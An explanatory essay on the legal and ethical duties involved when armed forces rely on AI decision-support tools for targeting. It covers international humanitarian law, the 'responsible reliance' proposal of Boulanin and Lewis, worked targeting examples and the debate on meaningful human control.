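# Responsible reliance on AI decision-support tools in armed conflict: who owes which legal and ethical duties

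## Background: decision-support tools and the law on attacks

AI decision-support tools are computer programs that help armed forces gather and analyse information and sometimes recommend a course of action, while a person formally makes the decision. Armed forces use them for supply, maintenance and war games, and also for targeting, which means finding people and objects to attack and deciding when and how to attack them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) cite reports of the use of such tools in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

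An officer who approves a strike with the help of an AI decision-support tool relies on software that other people wrote, data that other people collected, and colleagues who may not have checked either. In 2023 the researchers Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis proposed the term "responsible reliance" to describe what would make such reliance acceptable. Most of the legal duties come from international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

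### Decision-support tools and autonomous weapons

*Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), written by a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes decision-support tools as software that displays, combines or analyses data and in some cases makes recommendations or predictions. Blanchard and Bruun sort the tools' functions by how far they go: a tool may describe, by filtering reports and flagging the relevant ones; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; or prescribe, by proposing a course of action or a target. Earlier decision-support systems applied rules written by experts. The present debate concerns machine-learning software, including large language models, which can merge many sources of data but whose outputs are hard to explain.

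An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. A person may supervise the weapon and be able to override it, but it works without their input.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support tool harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore focus on limits set in advance, such as the types of target, the area and the duration, and on switches that stop the weapon. With a decision-support tool, preventing harm depends heavily on whether the user can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

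The line between decision-support tools and autonomous weapons is not always clear. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Its category therefore depends on the setting and the orders in force. Human approval can also become routine where target nominations arrive fast and operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Blanchard and Bruun describe a tool used like this as a de facto autonomous weapon, because the operator's oversight is only nominal. Some experimental programmes blur the line further by linking decision-support software to fire control, so that the software automatically cues a weapon for its user.

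Several lawyers think the debate has underrated the tools' influence on targeting. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that the tools are mere aids, since they now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, questions whether having a person authorise the strike is a sufficient safeguard. This is a good point, but there is still a distinction between supporting a decision and making it, because a decision-support tool always leaves at least one identifiable person with the power to refuse, and the law applies to how that person uses that power.

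### The targeting cycle

Armed forces plan and carry out attacks through a targeting cycle. It starts with a commander's aims, continues with finding and approving targets, and ends with the strike and an assessment of its effects. Doctrines divide the cycle differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases, while a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has separate phases for developing targets, for analysing which capabilities suit them and for the commander's decision. In practice the phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one.

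A commander and staff first decide what the operation should achieve. Decision-support tools have contributed little to this decision so far, although computer war games may influence what planners think is achievable.

In the search for targets, decision-support software combines satellite images, intercepted messages, phone records and social-media posts. It flags objects or changes that look unusual, and it can score people by how closely their habits match those of suspected fighters. The result may be a target nomination, which is an unapproved proposal to attack a person or object. Intelligence analysts compare this output with other material, if they have time, and pass a file to the officers who validate targets.

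Planners then match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A tool can map critical infrastructure around the site, refine the estimate and suggest a munition. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, supposedly trained on material that included military doctrine and humanitarian law. These outputs go to the planning staff, legal advisers and finally the commander who approves or refuses the strike.

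During the mission, tools update the target's position, alert operators when a tracked person reaches a certain place, and show which weapons are available. Operators and aircrew act on this information and can still call off the attack. Afterwards, analysts use tools to help assess the damage, and commanders use that assessment when deciding whether to strike again.

Being on a target list does not make something lawful to attack. NATO doctrine defines a "target" as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to create some effect. The United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower. At some point in the targeting cycle, people still have to decide whether a target is lawful to attack.

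Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a web feature, follows an invented case through such a process. Algorithms scanning satellite images flag twelve sites, among them a disused community centre with unmarked trucks. Software intercepts a text from a phone that has entered the area and translates it as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Registration data link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system rates his likely membership of the opposing army at seven out of ten, the threshold for classing someone as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms. Command signs off quickly and sends a surveillance drone. Its software labels four figures at the site as males of military age, based on their size and gait. The analyst urgently recommends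 a strike.

Airwars wrote the story as a criticism, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that one approval can involve several separate acts of reliance. The analyst relied on a translation, a phone register, a score, and whoever had decided that seven was enough.

### The rules on attack

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but many of these rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

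Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Use and circumstances change, so a label that was right when it was entered in a database may be wrong on the day of the attack.

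Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A tool can estimate how many people are in a building, but civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to judge what is excessive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against substituting statistical inference for the qualitative judgments that the law demands, including this one.

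Article 57 sets out the precautions that parties must take. In all military operations, they must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning where circumstances permit and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

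The protocol contains two presumptions for cases of doubt. A person is presumed to be a civilian, and an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is presumed not to be in military use. In July 2023 the US Department of Defense similarly revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. Neither text gives a percentage, so Christo's seven out of ten cannot settle the matter by itself. The analyst would need to know how often people with that score turn out to be civilians.

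Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, concludes that attackers in doubt must obtain more information before attacking, and that bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. His example is the American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which reportedly relied on satellite phone intercepts. Finding a phone does not necessarily mean finding its owner, who may have changed phones before the attack.

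Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of a tool into stages. Someone first decides which class of people is a lawful target, chooses a method for recognising its members, and picks the features that distinguish them. Each person is then classified, and finally identified and located for the attack. A mistake at any stage can make a civilian the target, which raises the question of how far back the duty to verify reaches.

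Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers all of these judgements. Planners might establish with great care that a factory is a military objective, then order the attack from such a height that the pilots cannot tell it from the civilian factories around it. If the law governed only the first judgement, sloppy identification could lawfully undo careful planning. The argument is persuasive. In software, features and thresholds are chosen before the operator sees anything, so part of the duty must be met before then too. Who bears that part is less clear, because Article 57 puts the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer at a supplier does not obviously do either.

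How much precaution the law requires depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". The usual reading is practicable or practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Britain first proposed a version that mentioned the success of military operations but not humanitarian interests, which it added when it ratified the protocol. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. For example, giving operators more time for each nomination means they process fewer, and demanding greater accuracy spares civilians but misses some fighters. On this reading, a state may weigh such disadvantages when it decides how much to verify, but may never use them to justify deliberately attacking civilians. This gives commanders considerable discretion, and Quéguiner records the worry that references to military success could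 allow them to put their own interests first.

Attackers most readily cite lack of time to justify taking fewer precautions, sometimes with reason. Quéguiner accepts that a target that appears suddenly calls for a faster procedure, provided the procedure still allows practical precautions. But some checks cannot be done faster. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the responsible commander said that his forces had lacked the time to develop a "pattern of life", an assessment of who is present around a target and how they move. Stewart and Hinds point out that observers can develop a pattern of life only in real time. Software can search old footage quickly, but old footage of Kabul would not have shown how the Taliban takeover had changed people's movements.

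Article 36 imposes a further duty, which applies before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own assessment, known as a legal review. Whether the duty extends to decision-support tools remains unsettled.

### What a commander could have known

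Lawyers judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available when it was made. A well-known source for this rule is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the situation, as it appeared to him, could honestly have led him to think the destruction was necessary.

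The standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but as Stewart and Hinds explain, the law still obliges them to draw on every source they have at the time before they decide. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal went further, saying that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets. Quéguiner adds that the law does not oblige a state to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but that its forces must use the most effective means reasonably available to them. A good tool may therefore raise the standard, because a check that would once have taken an analyst a week becomes feasible when software does it in a minute.

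In the very large majority of cases, Quéguiner writes, those who plan or decide on an attack act on indirect information from intelligence or reconnaissance services. He concludes that there are as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain. An intelligence service is liable for unreliable information. Planners cannot be expected to know the target personally, but they are liable if they receive reliable intelligence and reach the wrong decision through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Those who carry out the attack may not simply trust the planners. In Quéguiner's example, a tank driver ordered to fire on a bridge sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter beneath it. The driver must at least hold fire until they can leave, or ask for confirmation of the order given the changed circumstances.

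This is why reliance is a legal question. A mistaken strike is lawful if the commander took all feasible precautions and relied on a source that deserved it, but it may be a breach if any competent officer would have doubted the source. A decision-support tool is one more source to be judged this way. Stewart and Hinds want every output cross-checked against several others, but they concede that verification may be extremely difficult, because a small flaw in one algorithm's result can feed into a second and a third. Cross-checking can also fail when one tool has already merged the satellite images, intercepts and phone records, because a commander who consults "all available sources" may then be reading the same program's output several times.

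### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose an attack kills civilians because a target nomination was false and nobody caught the error. People who ask who is responsible may mean any of four things.

Under Article 85, a person commits a war crime by wilfully making civilians the object of attack, if death or serious injury follows, or by launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses. That wording would make it hard to convict an analyst who sincerely believed a false nomination, even if the analyst had checked it carelessly. However, the Yugoslavia tribunal read "wilfully" to include recklessness, which might cover someone who approved nominations without caring whether they were true.

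Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can also be guilty through inaction. Under Article 86, this happens when superiors knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or was about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. The breach must be a person's, and a program is not a subordinate, so a program's error alone does not make a commander liable in this way. But a commander who hears that analysts are approving nominations without scrutiny has received the kind of information Article 86 describes.

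State responsibility is a state's liability for breaches of international law attributable to it. A state answers for the acts of its armed forces, and a claimant need not prove that any individual committed a crime. According to Quéguiner, a state is responsible for negligence but not for a mistake made despite all feasible precautions. State responsibility fits a mistaken strike better than the other legal kinds of responsibility do, because it can cover failings spread over many people, none of whom committed a crime.

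People are morally responsible if they deserve blame or owe the victims an explanation, whether or not a court could hold them liable. They can include people to whom the law of war barely applies, such as a developer who knew the tool's error rate and didn't disclose it, or an official who bought the tool without asking for its error rate. A person's moral responsibility can also be lighter than their legal responsibility. For example, a junior analyst who had three minutes to do the work and no translator may deserve less blame than the people who designed the job.

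This list does not include the tool itself. The ICRC told the UN in April 2025 that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. The American law of war manual takes the same position on weapons. A tool can meet or fail a requirement, such as a maximum error rate or a display of the sources behind a nomination, but it cannot owe a duty because it cannot stand trial or pay compensation. "The tool's duties" can therefore only mean the duties of the people who build, test and field it. If a tool should show its sources, the developer must build the display, the tester must check whether analysts can use it under pressure, and the state must keep the tool out of service until they can.

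## The responsible reliance proposal of 2023

Boulanin and Lewis published their proposal in February 2023 as a position paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Boulanin is a researcher at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and Lewis is research director of the Program on International Law and Armed Conflict at Harvard Law School. A growing number of states were then promising that their armed forces would adopt AI responsibly and referring to a concept of "Responsible AI". Boulanin and Lewis wanted to help make that concept more concrete.

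Boulanin and Lewis argue that policy discussion has focused too narrowly on the interaction between an AI system and its end-user, the person who operates it or reads its output. Fulfilling a legal obligation in war involves many more people, who depend on one another, and they want the discussion to cover all of them. For example, an analyst looking at a target nomination cannot tell from the screen whether the developers trained the software on suitable images, or whether headquarters has lowered the score at which the software flags a person.

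Their central claim is about what states should do. To respect international humanitarian law and ensure accountability, they argue, states ought to devise and maintain a framework within which the people involved in using an AI tool in an armed conflict could responsibly rely on at least three things:

- the tool's technical aspects;
- the conduct of the other people involved in developing and using the tool;
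- the policies and processes that the state has put in place.

The duty to build the framework therefore falls on the state, although the people who need it are individuals. A state that gives an analyst a badly tested tool has failed in this duty before the analyst does anything. The words "at least" allow for further objects of reliance. The claim also covers any AI tool used in armed conflict, including autonomous weapon systems as well as decision-support tools.

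Boulanin and Lewis expect the notion to be a basis for spelling out what the law requires, prohibits and permits in areas such as tool design, human-machine interaction and the organisation of responsible command. To illustrate, the law might require a tool to show the date of every image behind a nomination, and prohibit its use in regions where it has not been tested.

### Where the idea came from

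In a 2022 book chapter, Lewis asked what must be in place for anyone to respect international law while using AI in war. For Lewis, respecting the law means observing it and making it possible to establish responsibility for violations. People acting for a state must understand well enough how the tool performs in the circumstances of its use, identify which law applies, assess beforehand whether the use would be lawful, and impose the limits the law requires. If the circumstances change during the operation, they must adjust those limits. Afterwards, they must assess whether the use was lawful and, if it was not, help bring about the consequences, such as reparation.

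Lewis similarly argued that outsiders, such as a judge or a foreign government, can respond to a violation only if they can discover that someone used the tool and can attribute that use to a state. Armed forces seldom disclose this information, and Lewis warned of a "double black box", in which military secrecy adds to the tool's technical opacity.

Lewis asked for an understanding of the whole "socio-technical system", meaning the software and the people and organisations around it. No analyst or commander could acquire all of this understanding alone. Under responsible reliance, however, people can act on knowledge that others hold, provided they have good grounds for relying on those others.

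The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof had meanwhile studied how armed forces divide the work of targeting. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on NATO doctrine, training courses, war games and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. A working group reviews each target several times, then a board of advisers and national representatives discusses it, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. All of this usually happens before anyone assigns the target to a unit.

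In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 fighter pilot who must bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives a package with the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer suggests the best moment. Satellite signals then guide the bomb. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and doesn't gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. Whether the pilot acts lawfully depends largely on trust in the superiors who validated the target, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system.

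Ekelhof describes control over such an attack as distributed across many people, and sometimes technologies, working in different phases of the targeting cycle. Boulanin and Lewis cite Ekelhof's dissertation, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019), which developed this view. The F-16 example favours this view because the target is fixed and planners have prepared the attack in advance and expect little civilian harm. Ekelhof acknowledges that a pilot's part in legal compliance may be very different when a target appears suddenly. Still, the example contains no machine learning, so AI clearly did not introduce reliance on unseen colleagues and equipment into targeting.

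### What would justify reliance

Boulanin and Lewis's list becomes more useful if one asks, for each object of reliance, what must be true, who must make it true and what evidence a user could have. The answers that follow elaborate on their proposal and are not part of it.

A user may rely on a tool's technical aspects if the tool does the particular task well enough in conditions like the present ones and the user knows where it tends to fail. The developer must build it to that standard and disclose its weaknesses. Testers, preferably independent of the developer, must measure its errors on realistic data. Coco and Dias, in a study of due diligence and AI, observe that virtually all current armed conflicts are in the developing world, while the people in the data used to train machine-learning systems have mostly been white. A low error rate measured on one population may therefore not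 hold for another. Good results can also go out of date. HLS PILAC, Lewis's programme at Harvard, reported on a meeting where participants discussed how weapons reviews can remain effective when developers update systems continually. At the least, somebody must decide which updates are large enough to require a new test.

The user's evidence might include a short test report, a display of the sources behind each nomination, and a record of how earlier nominations turned out. Many tools also attach a confidence score to their output. According to the abstract of Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, which draws on interviews with military practitioners, such scores are one way to increase users' trust. The scores deserve that trust only if they are calibrated, meaning that about ninety of every hundred nominations scored at 90 per cent prove correct. Armed forces may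 find calibration hard to establish. Ekelhof notes that after an air strike it may take an investigation on the ground to learn what the weapon did to the target and its surroundings. Without an investigation, armed forces cannot add mistakes to the tool's record, and the tool will look more reliable than it is.

Relying on other people's conduct is justified if they are competent, had the time and information to do their part, and would have reported any serious doubt. Each person owes the others honest work, and commanders must provide the training, the staff and an atmosphere in which a junior analyst can object. A user can know a colleague's qualifications and past work and can ask them questions, but usually can't reach a developer, so has to rely on written limits on the tool's use instead. The great danger is that people read an earlier signature as proof of a check that nobody made.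 As a simple precaution, each person can record what they did and did not check.

Reliance on state policies and processes requires that the rules work. The legal review, if there was one, must have covered the tool as the forces now use it, and reports of errors must reach someone with the power to withdraw the tool. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) distinguish the strategic level of treaties, national laws and export controls from the internal mechanisms that armed forces apply when they develop, acquire and deploy equipment. Users depend mostly on the internal mechanisms, which ministries, purchasing officials and senior commanders must make work. Boulanin has since examined the purchasing stage with Goussac in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026).

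Users have the least evidence about these policies, since reviews and contracts are often secret. They can at least ask for a summary of the review and find out whether earlier complaints changed anything. They will also notice when policies conflict. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns that using the tools to speed up targeting may encourage over-reliance on unverified output. If a state tells analysts to check every nomination but also sets a daily quota that leaves a minute for each, the instruction gives later reviewers no good reason for confidence.

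### One strike and four people

Suppose that a state is fighting an armed group that fires rockets from the area around a port. A decision-support tool scans satellite images of the port's 1,000 warehouses and flags those that look like rocket stores. In tests it flagged 90 per cent of real stores and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of ordinary warehouses. If 20 of the warehouses are stores, the tool will flag 18 of them, along with about 20 of the 980 ordinary ones. Slightly fewer than half of the warehouses it flags will be rocket stores, even though its error rates seem low. The tool has flagged one of the warehouses, and the commander has a day to decide.

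An image analyst first vets the nomination. Ekelhof explains that vetting in NATO's process means checking that the intelligence is correct and that the target performs the stated function for the enemy. The analyst may accept the images' time and coordinates without checking them, and the testers' figures too if they come from similar ports. But the analyst must look at the images themselves, not only at the label, and search for innocent explanations.

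The images show heavy lorries arriving at night. Suppose that this happens at 60 per cent of rocket stores but only 6 per cent of ordinary warehouses. The lorries then make the odds that the nomination is right ten times higher, raising them from 18:20 to 180:20, a probability of 90 per cent. But if the tool already used the lorries to make its nomination, this calculation counts the same evidence twice, so the analyst must find out what the tool used. The analyst also notices washing lines on the roof of the building next door. The software has no category for washing lines, and the analyst writes this down.

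Next, a targeting officer validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's objectives and the law, and that the analysis behind it is credible. The officer may accept the analyst's reading of the images without repeating it, but must check how old the reports are, whether they come from separate sources, whether the site is on a list of places not to attack, and what assumptions lie behind the estimate of civilian harm. One assumption is that the building next door is empty at night. Because of the note about the washing lines, the officer checks this with the staff who deal with aid agencies and learns that about forty displaced people are sleeping there.

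The legal adviser need not be able to read satellite images and may take the facts from the file, after asking how the others established them. The adviser must check whether these facts, if true, satisfy each part of the law on attacks, and whether the state reviewed this use of the tool. A review of only vehicles in open country would not cover warehouses in a crowded port. The adviser concludes that the warehouse is probably a lawful target, but that the forty neighbours sleeping nearby greatly change the assessment of proportionality. The adviser also asks whether the attackers could give a warning or strike at another time of day.

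The commander may rely on the analyst's observations, the officer's inquiries and the adviser's knowledge of the law. The commander must find out what the team does not know, whether anyone disagreed, and whether anything has changed since the file was written. The commander must also weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage. The commander asks whether the estimate of harm allows for the stored rockets exploding, and the officer admits that it does not. The commander then postpones the strike and orders a drone to watch the site, hoping to hit the lorries on an empty road.

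Nobody in this story had to understand the whole system or redo everyone else's work, but the outcome depended on a remark about washing lines reaching the commander. If the form had offered only "confirm" and "reject", the analyst might have correctly confirmed the warehouse, and the file would have omitted the forty people.

### The ethics of relying on others' work

Relying on other people is often the responsible thing to do. An analyst with ten years' experience reads satellite images better than most commanders, and a commander who insisted on checking every image would probably make more mistakes and have less time for decisions that only a commander can make. But trust needs good grounds, such as a person's training, a record that somebody has examined, and a habit of admitting doubt. High rank is a poor substitute for these, and so is a lack of complaints where people have no way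 to make them.

Trusting a colleague also differs morally from relying on software. A colleague who secretly skips a check wrongs the people who counted on it, whereas software owes no duties and so cannot wrong anyone. A user who "trusts the system" is therefore partly trusting the people behind it, and only they can betray that trust.

The amount of checking needed depends on what is at stake. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) links this to the just war principles of discrimination and proportionality, and one should expect more evidence when the humanitarian risk is higher. A planner can accept a tool's forecast of fuel consumption after a quick look because an error only wastes some fuel, but a decision to kill needs more checking because killing cannot be undone.

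A further check is worth making when it is expected to prevent more harm than the delay is expected to cause. Suppose that one more hour of drone footage would cut the chance of a mistaken strike from 10 to 2 per cent, and that a mistake would kill forty civilians. On average, the hour would save about three lives. The commander would need a serious reason to refuse it, such as signs that the group was about to fire the rockets at a town. In practice these numbers would be rough guesses, and the law cannot be reduced to such calculations. But they help show that both delay and haste can harm people, which commanders may overlook when a tool makes speed look like a benefit in itself.

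Some judgements should stay entirely with a person. Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, argue that only humans can carry out a state's obligations under humanitarian law, and must do so through "a conscientious and intentional operation of mind". Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, define "conscientious" as being aware of what the obligation requires and "intentional" as undertaking to fulfil it in good faith. A commander who adopts a program's assessment that the expected harm is not excessive, without considering the question, meets neither requirement. Whether the commander may use a program's estimate of the number of deaths as one input is a separate question, and Lewis and Sweeney set no general rule on the kind or degree of reliance allowed.

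Lewis and Sweeney call their premises only arguable, and part of their reasoning is historical. When the foundations of the present law were laid, states could act only through people, so the law assumes that people will carry it out. A government could reply that this history doesn't oblige states to keep acting through people. That reply has some legal force, but the moral case doesn't depend on history. Anyone who orders an attack should be able to explain to the survivors why the expected deaths seemed acceptable. A commander who merely accepted a program's output could only tell them what that output was.

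A commander can still delegate the decision to another officer, who then has to make the judgement and answer for it, whereas software cannot do either.

### Can everyone escape blame?

Critics might object that the proposal makes it easier to avoid responsibility. Suppose the forty people in the port had died. The commander relied on the adviser, who relied on the officer, who relied on the analyst, who relied on the tool, whose developer had warned that every output needed checking. Each of these people could blame somebody else. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

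The "responsibility gap" is a related worry with a different cause. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He argued that if neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine can predict what it will do, it seems unfair to blame either of them. This gap can arise with only one person involved, unlike the problem of many hands, which can occur even when every step is predictable. Lewis and Sweeney use the term differently, for cases in which a state could not be held responsible because the conduct is not attributable to any human acting for it.

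One answer to the critics is that a person who hands a task to someone else still has a duty to have good grounds for relying on them. In the port, the officer did not have to reread the images but did have to ask about the washing lines. The analyst's signature would not have excused an officer who ignored the note. Duties of this kind overlap, so several people can each be fully to blame for the same death. Ekelhof's pilot also shows that the work was already divided. A rule that placed all responsibility on whoever presses the switch would always identify someone to blame, but it would often be the wrong person.

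Overlapping duties help victims only if investigators can find out who did what. Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, proposes building a "responsibility matrix" into the metadata and logs of every AI system, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source. This would help considerably when many people contributed to a mistake, but less when there is a true responsibility gap, because even with a perfect log, investigators may find that everyone acted reasonably and the strike was still a mistake.

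Some philosophers appeal to collective responsibility in such cases. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that it could help with the responsibility gap in autonomous weapons, and the idea carries over to decision support. A staff that adopted a careless procedure together can be blameworthy as a group. State responsibility is another option, which Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, considers relatively underexplored.

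The objection still has some force when applied to people far from the battlefield. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns that those who create, deploy and maintain decision systems for war may face little accountability. It also describes the opposite problem, in which operators feel overly responsible for technology that is only one part of a complex system. Boulanin and Lewis's list includes the conduct of developers, which is better than considering only the end-user. But to hold developers to account, and not just rely on them, a state would need contracts and laws with penalties.

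### How much reliance is too much?

The other serious objection is that Boulanin and Lewis identify what is relied on but set no threshold for responsible reliance. Their three-part claim includes no maximum error rate, minimum checking time or required level of training. A government could therefore endorse the idea, declare that its existing procedures satisfy it and change nothing.

Boulanin and Lewis could fairly answer that they offer a basis for working out rules, and that no single threshold would suit every use. An error rate that is tolerable for finding damaged bridges may be intolerable for finding people to kill. The law on attacks also relies largely on words like "feasible" and "excessive", which have no numerical definition. But military manuals, court decisions and decades of argument have partly clarified what those words mean, and little such work has yet been done on "responsible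 reliance".

Later work from Lewis's programme narrows the gap somewhat. Lewis and Wiheba, who write about relief operations rather than targeting, ask officials to decide whether they will treat a tool's output as background information, as a recommendation that stands unless someone objects, or as decisive. They then list factors relevant to appropriate reliance, including how strongly the output will influence people in practice, whether users can understand and evaluate it, what they know of the tool's limits, and the quality of validation and training. A state can use this list to decide what to examine, but Lewis and Wiheba still do not specify what result would be good enough.

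Due diligence, the subject of Coco and Dias's study, is another candidate. In international law it generally means making reasonable efforts to prevent foreseeable harm, so it would require more of a state with better information and greater means. This would suit a technology that changes quickly, since testing that was adequate one year may be careless the next. Its weakness is that the state first decides what is reasonable, and others can usually challenge that decision only after people have died.

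A minimum standard seems possible even without agreement on numbers. Nobody can responsibly rely on a nomination if they don't know how often the tool is wrong in similar conditions, or if they lack the time or authority to reject it. A state could check both before fielding a tool, by asking a sample of its analysts what the error rate is and counting how often they reject a nomination. If they don't know the rate and almost never reject one, the state has good reason to suspend the tool's use in targeting until it finds out why.

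## Meaningful human control applied to decision support

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep real, not just formal, control over the use of force. Campaigners developed the idea for autonomous weapons ten years before Boulanin and Lewis proposed responsible reliance, and it is still far better known. Human Rights Watch and other groups now want to apply it to decision-support tools. This is difficult because a person approves every attack made with the help of such a tool and so already appears to be in control.

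### Article 36 and the philosophers

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a paper on British policy that April, it called for such control over individual attacks. A general who starts a campaign but leaves software to choose each target would not meet that demand.

In November 2013 Article 36 sent diplomats a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, that set out the requirements for meaningful human control in more detail. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a particular target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable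 for the outcome. In 2014 the group added that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no real control. So the group that proposed the idea had already considered something close to a decision-support tool.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of the idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it.

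The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If commanders have reason to spare civilians, the system should behave differently when civilians appear. A targeting system that keeps a house on its list after a family moves in fails this condition, even if someone is watching the screen closely.

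The tracing condition requires that the system's behavior be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A conscript who approves nominations without knowing how often they are wrong does not qualify. An engineer who knows the error rate but does not know that an army uses the software to choose people to kill does not qualify either.

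Neither condition requires anyone to steer the system at the moment it acts. On this theory, a machine that acts alone can therefore remain under human control if people have designed and limited it well. Someone sitting in front of a machine may also have no control over it.

### The American alternative

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense issued the main US policy, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*), in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since no single level suits every weapon and situation. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and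 when to activate a weapon, without choosing each target.

The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval, even if software finds the possible targets, ranks them and draws the operator's attention to them. A weapon can therefore be exempt from senior approval even if its operator simply picks from the top of a ranked list. A program that only nominates targets for a headquarters may not come under the directive, because it is not a weapon system.

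According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks, American diplomats have also objected that states interpret the rival term "human control" and similar terms differently. They would rather set out in detail what existing law requires and which measures help to carry it out. They have a point about the ambiguity, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise.

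### The weapons convention talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty now has 128 member states, which have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, in recent years through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

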